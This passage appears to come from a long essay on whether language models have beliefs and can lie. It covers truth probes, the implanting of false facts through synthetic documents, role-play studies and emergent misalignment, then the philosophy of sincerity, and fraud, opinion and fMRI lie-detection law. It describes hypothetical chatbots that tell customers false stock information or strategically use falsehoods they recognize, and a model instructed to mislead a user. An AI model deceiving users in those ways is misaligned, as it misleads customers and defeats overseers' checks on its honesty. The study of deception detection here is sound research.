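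Models trained on the documents did well on both kinds of test. They used the false facts in tasks that never mentioned them and usually kept asserting them in debate, sometimes trying to persuade the other model. Prompted models also used the false facts but often stopped asserting them when challenged. Models with edited weights did badly on both kinds of test.

The document method worked less well for blatant falsehoods. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel's verdict on Juliet seems to fit this model, because it shows part of the pattern that goes with believing the false law and part of the pattern that goes with rejecting it.

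The researchers then applied a truth probe trained on general knowledge. For most of the facts, the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, in both prompted models and models trained on documents. So a truth probe can give similar readings for a claim that a model will defend at length and one that it drops when challenged. The reading shows how the model represents the claim in that context, but not how firmly the model holds it.

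In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction in a model's activations that would distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, then trained probes to separate true from false using these and 20 facts they hadn't implanted, holding out one subject at a time for testing. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. The ones they missed were among the most plausible: all the invented events dated too recently to have appeared in the model's original training data, and three of the five invented earlier events.

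A successful probe of this kind doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style. If a model has thoroughly absorbed the claim about cakes and tells a user to set the oven to 450°F, it is better described as making an honest mistake, and any deception is by the people who wrote the documents.

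### A false line in an assigned part

A model can tell one user that the Earth orbits the Sun and deny it to another while playing Aristotle. Like an actor's line, the denial is not a lie as long as the second user knows the model is playing a part.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a part changes what a model represents as true. They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical characters from past periods. For each, they collected claims accepted at the time but now known to be false, such as that an invisible ether carries light. They got the model to play the characters by prompting it, by giving it a list of biographical answers, and by training it on 300 replies in character. They also tried Open Character Training, a more thorough method that trains a model to prefer replies that fit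 a written description of the character's outlook, and then to describe itself in character.

For comparison, they examined models with emergent misalignment. This occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model malicious on many unrelated subjects.

To measure changes in what a model represents as true, the researchers rescaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also had each model state a false claim and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

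| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 replies in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers different falsehoods from the other two rows, and its probe figure comes from claims such as denials of historical atrocities, so the comparison is rough.

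After the lighter training, the models spoke convincingly in character but rarely defended the character's mistaken beliefs. They often withdrew a claim without dropping the role. A general readiness to back down doesn't fully explain this, because the same models defended 65 per cent of the true statements that their characters would have accepted. The probe results are less clear. The period's false beliefs scored 0.43 on average after this training, well below the 0.86 for its true ones but not low enough to be clearly classed as false, perhaps because many of them sound plausible.

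Open Character Training went further, making Llama more likely to deny modern discoveries that the character's contemporaries would have rejected, and the probe readings moved in the same direction. The comparison to an actor reciting lines is less convincing when a model defends a claim, reasons from it and begins to represent it as true.

Slocum and colleagues found that a prompt could make a probe classify a falsehood as true, but Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting had little effect on probe readings. This may be because the prompts had different purposes. Slocum and colleagues chose the wording that best persuaded the model that a claim was true, while Sturgeon and colleagues only told the model to play a role, such as Darwin.

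Whether a false statement is innocent also depends on whether the listener knows it is part of a role. Suppose a company's system prompt tells a model to play a cheerful salesman who says that every product is in stock. The customer can't see the prompt and takes the answer as a claim about the shop. The assigned role doesn't excuse the falsehood, just as a script wouldn't excuse an actor who phoned strangers in character to sell them things. Ren and colleagues left obvious role-play and silly scenarios out of MASK because nobody would be deceived by them.

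### Whose belief is it?

So far "the model" has meant both the thing that has the belief and the thing that speaks. In people these are the same, but a language model takes part in many conversations at once and can present itself very differently in each. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates for what would have the beliefs, if there are any.

The most obvious candidate for what holds the beliefs is the network, defined by its weights. Beckmann and Butlin report that David Chalmers rejects this option, partly because a network doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. A particular machine is no better, since a service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine handles many conversations at once.

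A virtual instance is the network as it runs in one conversation, regardless of the hardware it runs on. Chalmers prefers a "thread", which can continue when a service switches to another network mid-conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch replaces one mind with another. They cite research in which Claude was asked to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and represented the word "rabbit" before it began the next line. If a different network took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the text but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead.

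Beckmann and Butlin add two views based on personas, by which they mean stable characters with recognizable values and traits, such as the helpful assistant or the malicious character that emergent misalignment brings out. On the instance-persona view, a conversation that moves from one persona to another contains two minds in succession. On the model-persona view, each persona of a network is a single mind present in every conversation where it appears, so it could believe contradictory things at once if two users told it different news. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between these views and the virtual instance view.

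Other philosophers doubt that characters can have beliefs at all. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) calls this position illusionism and argues against it. On Dennett's account, a character plausibly has beliefs if attributing them to it helps us explain and predict what it does.

Whether the believer is the network or something specific to each conversation affects what an evaluator may compare. MASK takes the belief from answers to neutral questions and the statement from a reply to a separate pressure prompt. If the network is the believer, a conflict between the two means it has contradicted itself. If each conversation has its own believer, the neutral answers come from a different believer than the one making the statement. They are still useful evidence of what the speaker believes, because the same weights supply both conversations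 with the same facts, but only if nothing in the pressure prompt changed that belief. To guard against this, Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claimed to present new evidence.

Taking both readings from one conversation solves that problem but may not satisfy someone who holds the instance-persona view. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it had told the truth, they tried to get it to drop the character the prompt had given it. If that produced a different mind, the confession was about what another mind had said. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises the same difficulty because it trains a separate persona within a model to report what the model knows.

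The difficulty is smaller if most assigned parts are shallow. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from roles. They use Sturgeon and colleagues' results to argue that Darwin is only a role, which the underlying assistant can play without adopting his beliefs. A salesman assigned by a system prompt is probably a role too. If so, the evaluator could attribute the belief to the assistant and ask whether the assistant was misleading the customer.

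The dispute matters most for probes whose readings change with the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin cite Lampinen and colleagues' study as evidence that the truth direction shows what the current persona represents as true. If the persona is the believer, then when the model calls itself a god and the probe classifies that claim as true, the probe may have correctly measured the persona's sincere belief. Someone who thinks the network is the believer would say that the probe has stopped tracking the belief, since the same network denied being a god a few turns earlier. Both accounts are consistent with the same activations, so more readings from that probe could not settle the dispute.

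Probe results can also depend on whose words the model is processing. In a preliminary experiment, Beckmann and Butlin measured how closely Qwen 3 32B's activations matched the assistant persona. While the model processed the user's messages, the measurement seemed to reflect the user's character more than the model's own. Sturgeon and colleagues placed their test statements in the user's messages, though they got similar results when they moved them into the model's replies. To test whether a speaker contradicted its own belief, an evaluator should probe the speaker's own words in the conversation where it made the claim.

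## The sincere speaker whose other beliefs contradict her words: whether she lies

When a person speaks, there is only one possible believer, but it can still be unclear whether she means what she says. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke describes a woman who judges that degrees from other countries are as good as those from her own, although her hiring decisions show that she doesn't really believe it. Suppose she tells a foreign applicant that the degrees are equally good. She isn't knowingly hiding anything, but a colleague who had read her past decisions might say that she told the applicant the opposite of what she believes.

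This recruiter is much like Schwitzgebel's Juliet, and philosophers would disagree in the same ways about what she believes. That dispute affects whether she is insincere, and whether she lies, only if sincerity depends on what a speaker believes.

### Conscious judgment or belief

Stokke argues in *Lying and Insincerity* (2018) that insincerity is "shallow", meaning that it depends on a speaker's conscious attitudes and not on anything deeper. On this view, the recruiter is sincere because she consciously judges the degrees to be equal. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, people can't always tell what they believe deep down, and Stokke bases sincerity on what we can hold a speaker responsible for, namely her explicit beliefs and conscious motives.

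On the rival view, sincerity depends on what the speaker believes, consciously or not. Chan and Kahane (2011), in *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, describe this as the dominant view until recently. If the recruiter's decisions show what she believes, then on this view she is insincere, as is Juliet.

The belief view gives a less plausible result if we reverse the example and imagine a second recruiter, who consciously judges that foreign degrees are inferior but has always hired as if they were equal. To flatter an applicant, she tells him that his degree is as good as a local one. If her conduct shows her real belief, she has said something she believes, so she is sincere on the belief view even though she was trying to deceive him. Stokke counts her as insincere, because for him it is enough that she consciously believes her statement is false, even if her unconscious beliefs support it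 to some extent.

Chan and Kahane list four alternatives to the belief view and argue that all of them face counterexamples too. Applied to the two recruiters, and assuming that conduct alone reveals belief, the five accounts give these verdicts:

| An assertion is insincere if the speaker | First recruiter | Flatterer |
|---|---|---|
| does not believe it | insincere | sincere |
| does not express a belief in it | insincere | insincere |
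| does not believe that she believes it | sincere | insincere |
| does not assent to it | sincere | insincere |
| expresses none of these states | sincere | insincere |

On the second account, the flatterer is insincere because her remark comes from a wish to please, not from her belief that the degrees are equal. The last three accounts all seem to give the right verdicts here, but the last has trouble with outbursts. If a woman shouts "You betrayed me!" at her sister and on reflection sincerely denies it, her outburst may have expressed a belief. The outburst would then count as sincere on that account, although she would say she hadn't meant it.

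### Self-deceived speakers

Unlike the two recruiters, a self-deceived person has an obvious motive for being wrong about herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of Allison, who believes, against most of the evidence, that her daughter has no learning difficulties. Suppose she says this to a teacher.

Alfred Mele thinks that self-deception requires only a false belief that someone reaches because her desires bias how she treats the evidence. If so, Allison believes what she tells the teacher, and she is sincere on the belief view. Other philosophers think she also believes that her daughter is struggling, and that this belief drives her efforts to avoid the thought. She is still sincere on the belief view, because she does believe what she says. A third group gives a different account of what the self-deceiver believes. On Eric Funkhouser's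 account, for example, Allison would only falsely believe that she believes her daughter is fine, so she would be insincere on the belief view.

Stokke's view seems to make her sincere in all three cases, which may be too lenient. If Allison leaves the school reports unopened because she suspects what they contain, she bears some responsibility for her mistake. A defender of Stokke could reply that she is at fault for how she treats the evidence and not for what she says to the teacher. But Mele's revised 2012 conditions for self-deception include consciously believing that there is a significant chance of being wrong. If Allison has that doubt and tells the teacher flatly that nothing is the matter, she is overstating her conscious confidence, and even on Stokke's view she could be somewhat insincere.

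In *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, Unnsteinsson (2023) argues that a speaker's unconscious states can determine whether she is sincere. He imagines a man who firmly believes that his friend Peg should have a golden bathtub for her birthday, but who would be ashamed to admit this, even to himself. The man tells his assistant, "A golden bathtub would be nice", and thinks he is only making a suggestion. If the assistant buys a gold chaise longue instead, she has misunderstood him.

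Unnsteinsson reaches this conclusion from two rival theories of meaning. One holds that what a speaker means depends on the attitude he intends to produce in the hearer, and the other that it depends on the attitude his words express. Unnsteinsson argues that both theories should allow the hidden belief about the bathtub to determine what the speaker means. Since sincerity depends on the same attitude, the hidden belief can also determine whether the speaker is sincere.

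The argument works only because the words about the bathtub fit both a firm belief and a tentative suggestion. Unnsteinsson points out that the argument doesn't extend to a speaker who believes one thing and asserts the opposite. A speaker can't normally use "It's raining" to directly express the belief that it isn't raining. Likewise, "Foreign degrees are as good as ours" can't express the recruiter's belief that they are worse, so his argument gives no reason to call her insincere.

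### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran offers a different reason to take the recruiter's words seriously. Webber (2015) explains in *Habituation and First-Person Authority* that Moran starts by noting that people usually answer "Do you believe it will rain?" by thinking about the weather, not about themselves. Someone who concludes from the evidence that it will rain thereby forms the belief. Her statement "I believe it will rain" has authority because she has made up her mind, not because she has observed it. Moran therefore denies that such statements are just a source of information that a more accurate technology might one day replace. On his view, a perfect brain scan could reveal what the recruiter believes but couldn't decide for her whether the degrees are equal.

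Moran accepts that this authority sometimes fails. In his example, a woman in psychoanalysis concludes from her own behavior that she believes a sibling betrayed her. But when she considers whether the sibling did betray her, she may decide that the sibling did not. Webber says she could then correctly report that she believes there was no betrayal, while still holding the older belief.

Two accounts in the table also differ on whether this patient is sincere. If she trusts the analyst's evidence more than her own reflection, she may not believe that she believes her sister is innocent. But she does assent to her sister's innocence when she considers the question. If she says "My sister never betrayed me", she is insincere on the account based on beliefs about one's own beliefs, but sincere on the account based on assent. The second verdict seems better, since she is telling us what she thinks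 happened.

Webber objects that Moran treats the survival of the old belief as a breakdown, when it may be normal. His argument is mainly about desires. Someone who has planned for years to become a philosopher may decide on good grounds to do something else, but still envy a friend who stayed in philosophy. Repeated use in reasoning and action has made the old desire hard to remove. Webber thinks there is some evidence that the same happens with beliefs, and that at least one form of implicit bias is better explained as a habitual belief than as an association or an alief.

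If the recruiter has spent years sorting applications on the assumption that foreign degrees are worse, she probably won't lose that belief by thinking about it for an afternoon. When she says that foreign and domestic degrees are equal, she can be sincerely and authoritatively reporting what she has concluded, yet the applicant learns little about how she will treat him.

### Whether the recruiter lies

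If the recruiter believes that foreign degrees are worse, she seems to lie by the traditional definition, because she says something she believes is false and wants the applicant to believe it. She would be lying without knowing it, which is hard to accept. An ordinary liar's belief that her statement is false helps her choose what to say and makes her avoid questions that might expose her. The recruiter's hidden belief does neither, and she might happily show the applicant her hiring records. Even if we say that she lies, she doesn't speak in order to mislead, so a finding of deception would be mistaken.

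If the recruiter holds contradictory beliefs, whether she is lying depends on how the definition of lying states the belief condition. The traditional condition requires only that she believe her statement is false, and she does. Carson's condition requires that she not believe her statement. This is usually easier to meet, but she doesn't meet it, because she believes both that the degrees are equal and that they aren't. She therefore isn't lying under Carson's definition.

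Stokke drops the intention to deceive from the definition of lying. For him, a liar says something she believes is false and proposes to make it common ground, meaning something that everyone accepts for the purposes of the conversation. He wants the definition to include bald-faced lies. In the *Godfather* films, for example, Pentangeli testifies that he never knew a godfather, although he has signed a statement to the contrary and everyone in the room knows it. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* questions whether such lies are always free of deception, since the denial might lead people to doubt the earlier statement.

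Which beliefs count matters much more when a definition of lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. If Stokke's definition included unconscious beliefs, the recruiter would be lying every time she gave her honest opinion of foreign degrees. He avoids this by claiming that only conscious attitudes matter. A definition that does require an intention to deceive can avoid it by saying that a liar must aim to make the hearer believe something the liar takes to be false.

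### What people say when words and conduct conflict

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own sense of when to say that someone believes something. Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, asked other people to judge stories based on Capgras syndrome. In this rare disorder, a patient insists that an impostor has replaced someone close to him, but typically goes on living with the supposed impostor and doesn't call the police.

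In the first experiment, 121 people read about Don, who recovers from a brain injury but tells everyone that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine. In one version he still eats with her and sleeps in the same bed, and in the other he refuses to. For both versions, between 90 and 100 per cent of readers said that Don believed, or thought "at least on some level", that Katherine was an impostor, and his conduct made no significant difference to their answers.

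In the second experiment, with 202 people, Don always went on living with Katherine as before, but he called her an impostor either once or every day. Participants rated one statement about him on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The averages were:

| Statement | He said it once | He said it every day |
|---|---|---|
| Don believes she is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
| Don thinks she is an impostor | 0.19 | 1.50 |
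| Don believes she is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 |
| Don thinks she is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |

Rose and colleagues conclude that frequent assertion is a stronger sign of belief than even a long and consistent record of conduct. But when Don said it only once, people judged by his conduct and tended to deny that he believed it. So the recruiter's single remark to an applicant might be only weak evidence of belief.

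People were also willing to attribute contradictory attitudes to Don. In a third experiment, 55 people read about the version of Don who repeats himself daily, and rated both the claim that he took Katherine for an impostor and the claim that he took her for his wife. Those whose questions used "thinks" tended to agree with both (1.63 for impostor, 0.70 for wife), while those whose questions used "believes" tended to agree only with the first. When another 137 people had to choose, 63 per cent said that Don "actually believes" Katherine is an impostor rather than "just imagines" it. When the choice was instead between imagining it and thinking it at least on some level, 90 per cent said he thinks it.

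The last experiment comes closest to testing an ordinary speaker. In it, 120 people read about Don, who has either a psychiatric disorder or a passion for mystery novels and tells his boss, "you're really a foreign spy". When Don had the disorder, average agreement that he believes this rose from 3.53 if he said it once to 5.43 if he said it daily, apparently on a scale from 1 to 7. When he loved mystery novels, it rose only from 3.37 to 4.27, which is barely above neutral. Participants may have thought the novel reader was joking. Still, the result suggests that repetition does less to convince people that a speaker believes what he says when he isn't deluded.

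Rose et al. (2017), in *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, gave versions of the first story to 5,788 people in 22 countries. They propose that, when judging what someone believes, people consider her assertions first and disregard the rest of her behavior if she asserts something sincerely. The earlier result for a single assertion fits this proposal only if participants doubted that Don meant what he said, but participants in the five earlier experiments were not asked whether he was sincere or lying. Don's conduct is also easier to explain away than the recruiter's. He might share meals with an impostor because he has nowhere else to go, whereas we would expect someone who thinks foreign applicants' degrees are worse to reject those applicants.

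### Thick and thin belief

In *Belief through Thick and Thin*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015) suggest why the words "thinks" and "believes" drew different answers about Don. They distinguish two ordinary categories of belief, thin and thick. A thin belief requires only that a person represent something as true and store it as information. A thick belief is a thin belief plus some emotion or commitment, such as being glad that it is true, openly endorsing it, or acting to promote it.

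One of their stories concerns Karen, a physics student whose parents taught her that the earth is at the center of the universe. She still holds that the earth doesn't revolve around the sun, but she answers "true" when an exam says that it does. Only 11 per cent of one group said Karen believes the earth revolves around the sun, while 66 per cent of another group said she thinks so "at least on some level". A third group read an extra sentence in which Karen tells her friends that she can't deny the evidence, and 61 per cent of them said she believes it. The study had 329 participants.

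The third group's answers are weak evidence for two kinds of belief, because the extra sentence may have led people to think that Karen had changed her mind. Buckwalter and colleagues avoided this problem in a follow-up. They gave 100 people either the original story or one about a border collie, Cassie, who barks the answers to sums, and asked each person both questions. For Karen, 20 per cent said that she believes it and 52 per cent that she thinks it on some level. For Cassie and the sum 2 + 2 = 4, the figures were 46 and 68 per cent.

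The phrase "at least on some level" may also just make people more willing to say that someone knows or believes something. In the original story, 47 per cent of those who answered the question about what Karen thinks said that she knows the earth revolves around the sun. When the researchers added the phrase to the question about knowledge as well, 80 per cent of a separate group of 64 people said so. But the phrase made little difference when the person in the story was guessing. Another 107 people read about Sloan, who has skipped all his astronomy classes and guesses an exam answer at random. Of those asked whether, at least on some level, he thinks his answer is right, 28 per cent said yes, compared with 23 per cent of those asked simply whether he believes it.

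On this distinction, the recruiter could have a thick belief that the degrees are equal, because she openly endorses it, and a thin belief that they aren't, which affects whom she hires. She would also have a thin belief that they are equal, since thick belief includes thin belief. Calling her a liar solely because of the thin belief that they aren't equal would ignore what she has endorsed. A truth probe seems at best to detect something like a thin belief, though Buckwalter and colleagues weren't writing about language models. Even a very good probe wouldn't show that a model had endorsed what the probe detects.

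### If the speaker is not conscious

Stokke's view applies directly to a language model only if the model has conscious attitudes. If it has none, the view can't be used to separate its sincere assertions from its insincere ones. All of them would be insincere if sincerity requires a matching conscious attitude, and none would be if insincerity requires a conscious belief that the statement is false.

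An evaluator could look for something that plays the same role as conscious judgment but doesn't require experience. The philosopher Gregory argues that there is something it is like to make a sincere assertion. If that feeling is essential to sincerity, a substitute without experience would not be enough. But Gregory uses the idea to explain how people are justified in attributing beliefs to themselves, and the feeling might be a sign of sincerity rather than what makes an assertion sincere.

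One possible substitute is whether the speaker can report the belief. Unnsteinsson calls a belief explicit if it affects a person in the normal way and she is disposed to say sincerely that she has it. This definition doesn't mention experience, but using it to test sincerity would be circular because it already includes the word "sincerely". An evaluator might instead require only that the model be able to put the state into words, and the work on verbalizable representations might help her check this. The flatterer could say that she thinks foreign degrees are worse, but the first recruiter would have no such thought to report.

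The first recruiter could acquire one, however, by reading her own hiring records, just as Moran's patient learns about her belief from the evidence of her behavior. A model could likewise report a bias after reading a summary of its past decisions. The evaluator would therefore have to check whether the model can report the state when it considers the subject itself, without such evidence.

The other substitute is control of deliberate speech, which is closer to Moran's idea of making up one's mind. The relevant state is the one that guides the model when it works out what to say. Suppose a model has instructions to mislead a user about Australia's capital and answers "Sydney" because it represents the capital as Canberra. If researchers edited its activations to represent the capital as Sydney, it should switch to some other city. In a model like the first recruiter, editing the state that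 lowers its ratings of foreign applicants should change the ratings, but the model would go on saying that the degrees are equal.

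## What courts, regulators and developers must show about belief

If the foreign applicant sued the recruiter over what she told him, the judge would ask what his particular claim required him to prove and wouldn't need a theory of sincerity. Some legal claims fail if the speaker believed her own words, but others can succeed regardless.

### Fraud without a contrary belief

*Derry v Peek* (1889), decided by the House of Lords, is the leading English case on fraud. Sir Henry Peek had bought shares in a tram company whose prospectus stated that it had the right to use steam trams instead of horse-drawn ones. In fact the company still needed approval from the Board of Trade, which later refused. Peek sued William Derry and the other directors for deceit but lost, because they had honestly believed that the company would get approval.

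In *Derry v Peek*, Lord Herschell described three ways to commit fraud. A person may make a false statement knowing it is false, without believing it, or recklessly, without caring whether it is true. He regarded the reckless speaker as having no real belief in what she says. A careless speaker does believe her statement, but on poor grounds, which may be evidence of fraud but aren't fraud in themselves.

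For fraud, it is enough that the speaker lacks the belief she expresses, whereas lying, on the traditional definition, requires her to believe that what she says is false. A system with no beliefs would meet the condition for fraud, which is close to Carson's loosened condition for lying. Courts avoid finding that such a system committed fraud because the defendant is always a person or a company.

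Herschell's test would also change the verdict on what Liu and colleagues call confabulation, which looked like overconfidence rather than lying. In a confabulation, the model answers confidently although the probe reading is close to 50%. A person who flatly tells a buyer that a house has no termites, while thinking it about as likely as not, doesn't believe what she is saying. If a probe really measured a model's degree of belief, the model's confabulations would be more like her statement than like an honest mistake.

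### What "we believe" asserts

The U.S. Supreme Court considered statements of opinion in 2015, in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council*. When the pharmacy company Omnicare sold shares in 2005, it said it believed its contracts with drug suppliers and healthcare providers complied with the law. The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported. A group of investors sued under a law that makes companies liable if they misstate or omit material facts in the documents they file before selling shares.

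Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that an opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But anyone who states an opinion asserts one fact, that she "actually holds the stated belief". If Omnicare had privately thought its contracts illegal, it would have misstated a fact about itself. The investors didn't dispute Omnicare's sincerity, so they lost on this point.

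The investors could still argue that Omnicare had left something out. According to the ABA Journal's *Misleading corporate statements of opinion can be basis for investor suits*, Kagan reasoned that an investor may take an opinion to imply something about how the speaker formed it. For example, an investor who reads that a company believes its contracts are lawful may assume that it asked a lawyer. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that the missing facts can concern either the company's inquiries or its knowledge. The Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether Omnicare had misled investors in this way.

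### Deception without intent

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses a test for deception that doesn't mention belief. Restating its 1983 policy, the FTC (2016) calls a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and likely to affect what they do or decide. Examples in the 1983 statement include misleading price claims, bait-and-switch sales and failure to provide promised services.

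Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a sold-out heater is in stock. The FTC could call this deceptive whether the chatbot was following instructions, repeating an old stock list or making something up. It could also object to a true but misleading reply, like Mary's remark that Valentino had been ill. The agency need not decide whether the chatbot stated something it believed to be false, so a ruling that a company's chatbot deceived customers is not a deception finding as defined here.

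This may be the better test for customers, since they lose an afternoon either way. But the shop has to fix the problem. Updating the stock list will help if the chatbot made an honest error, but it may do nothing if the chatbot has learned that false answers increase sales.

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) proposes a standard that also avoids questions about belief but is less strict about honest mistakes. It would require AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. The paper presents the standard as a generalization of lying that is easier to assess. The standard is stricter than the rule in *Derry v Peek*, because a speaker with an honest but badly founded belief can still be negligent.

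Probes are better suited to this standard than to a test of lying. If a probe regularly detects when a chatbot's statements about stock are false, the chatbot's activations contain information that could have corrected them. This is evidence that the chatbot could have done better, even if nobody can say whether the probed state is a belief. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model may have had no way to use that information. In that case, it could feasibly have answered correctly only if its developer could have built it to use the information.

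### Ayres and Balkin's risky agents

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) give a more general reason for lawyers not to inquire into a system's mental states. Many laws make liability depend on what someone intended. Ayres and Balkin think current AI systems have no human-like intentions, so a company might escape liability by using a system to do what would be unlawful if an employee did it deliberately. To prevent this, they would judge AI systems by objective standards, such as reasonable care. A court could also presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its conduct. The people who design, deploy and use the system would be responsible for the harm.

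Smolin and Wilder's evidence that capable models behave as if they had coherent degrees of belief doesn't refute this. Even if a model has beliefs and intentions, a court can't fine or imprison it, and the company that profits from it is still the sensible defendant.

Whether a developer took reasonable care may depend on something like the model's beliefs. Suppose two chatbots each make false statements in 2 per cent of their test conversations. One makes its errors at random, while the other recognizes most falsehoods and uses them when they help it reach a goal. The second could do much more harm in a new setting where falsehoods are useful, and its test results would understate that risk. A careful developer would want to know which kind it had built, so an objective standard can't entirely remove the question of what the model represents as true.

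### Whose belief the case is about

A language model isn't a legal person, so a fraud case about a chatbot concerns the state of mind of a person or company. A company acts through people, and courts can attribute their knowledge to it. If a shop's manager wrote a prompt telling its chatbot to say that everything is in stock, knowing that some of its answers would be false, the shop could be liable for fraud even if the chatbot believed those answers.

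More often, nobody at the company knows about a particular false answer until a customer complains. The developer may still know that its probe often contradicts the model's claims about what is in stock. How much this proves depends on how accurate the probe is. On the BoolQ questions, GPT-J's probe was barely more accurate than the model, so a developer who ignored disagreements with a probe like that would hardly be reckless. If the probe had a good record on this kind of statement, and the developer kept advertising the chatbot's answers as reliable, a court might infer that the developer didn't care whether the answers were true.

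Suppose instead that the developer, while selling shares, writes in its filing, "We believe our model is honest." Under *Omnicare*, investors could ask whether the company really believed this and whether it left out an internal study suggesting that the model was not honest. The study could matter even if philosophers never agree on whether the model has beliefs, because investors might reasonably have expected the company to have no such result.

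This gives developers a reason not to examine their models' activations, since a developer that never does so will have no troubling probe results to disclose or explain. A negligence standard reduces that incentive because a court can also consider what the developer should have found out.

### The brain scans in *United States v. Semrau*

American courts have already decided a case about a person that is more instructive than any case about a probe offered as evidence of a model's belief would be. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. The doctors recorded one billing code, and Semrau had his staff bill Medicare and Medicaid under another that paid more. To convict him of healthcare fraud, prosecutors had to prove that he intended to defraud. He said he had acted in good faith and offered a brain scan to support this.

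In *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, Judge Jane Stranch (2012) describes lie detection by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that indicate which parts of the brain are active. Steven Laken, who ran a company that sold the test, had scanned volunteers who "stole" a ring or a watch and then answered questions about it. He and his colleagues identified the brain regions that deception most consistently activated. Most of the studies he described reported accuracy between 86 and 97 per cent, but a 2009 study of a mock sabotage reported only 71 per cent.

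Laken scanned Semrau twice in December 2009. The results were "not deceptive" for questions about the billing codes and "deceptive" for questions about charges for another kind of test. Laken blamed fatigue for the "deceptive" result, repeated that part in January with shorter questions, and got "not deceptive". The trial court refused to let him testify, the jury convicted Semrau on three counts, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld both the exclusion of Laken's testimony and the convictions.

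Laken's method resembles a deception probe more than a truth probe, because he looked for brain activity that accompanies lying rather than the brain's representation of a particular statement. But the court's objections apply to both kinds of probe.

**Error rates.** The court accepted that the method's error rate outside the laboratory was unknown. Laken described "a huge false positive problem", in which the test marked 60 to 70 per cent of truthful people as liars. In one study it cleared only 6 per cent of them. He used this to dismiss Semrau's failed test, but Peter Imrey, a statistician, testified that it didn't mean a person who fails has only a 6 per cent chance of being a liar. That chance also depends on how often the test catches liars and how common liars are. *More on Semrau* (2012), a legal commentary, criticises the opinion for not making clear which error rate it is discussing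 at each point, but credits the court with seeing that one figure isn't enough.

Researchers can measure both kinds of error for a probe cheaply, by running thousands of labeled statements through a model. The harder problem is the one Imrey identified. Take an invented probe that flags 95 per cent of lies and 5 per cent of honest statements. If 1 per cent of a model's statements are lies, then 10,000 statements include 100 lies, of which the probe flags 95, and 9,900 honest statements, of which it flags 495. The chance that a flagged statement is a lie is

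95 / (95 + 495) = 0.16.

So five out of six accusations would be false. If half the statements were lies, 95 per cent of those the same probe flagged would be lies. Nobody knows how often a deployed model lies, and finding out would require a reliable detector, which nobody has.

**Realistic conditions.** Laken's volunteers were between 18 and 50 years old and risked losing a small payment, whereas Semrau was 63 and risked prison. The court also doubted whether anyone could check the method against real lies, because only Semrau knew whether he was lying.

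Probes do somewhat better here, because when researchers induce a model's falsehoods, they know a good deal about what caused them. But these experiments have much the same limitation as the mock thefts, since a probe that detects lies a model was instructed to tell may miss lies it tells without instruction. The readings that reversed during long conversations also show how much the setting can matter.

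Semrau's scan could show at most what he believed when he was tested, about six years after the billing began. Probes can largely avoid this problem, because a developer with the same weights and the full text of a conversation can reconstruct, at least approximately, the model's activations at the moment it made a disputed statement.

Laken conceded that his test measured whether Semrau was truthful overall, and that Semrau could have lied on some of the most important questions. The court thought this of little use to jurors who had to judge dozens of separate bills. A truth probe classifies each sentence separately, as a court would need, but good average accuracy doesn't guarantee that it classifies the disputed sentence correctly.

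The court was troubled that Laken tested Semrau again after a bad result, since an examiner could keep testing anyone until they passed. Prosecutors hadn't known about the scans, so Semrau also risked nothing by taking them. Someone who offers a probe result has even more chances to get the result she wants, because she can try many layers, training sets and cut-offs and present the most favorable combination. She could answer the objection by choosing all three before looking at the disputed statement and letting the other side run the probe too. For commercial models, that requires the developer's cooperation.

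Federal judges treat general acceptance by scientists as one consideration among several, but some state courts have made it the only one. *fMRI and Lie Detection*, from the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, reports that a month before the *Semrau* ruling, a Maryland judge excluded an fMRI test from a murder trial solely because it lacked this acceptance. Truth probes would also have trouble meeting this standard, because researchers widely accept that linear probes can extract information from activations but still dispute whether that information amounts to a belief.

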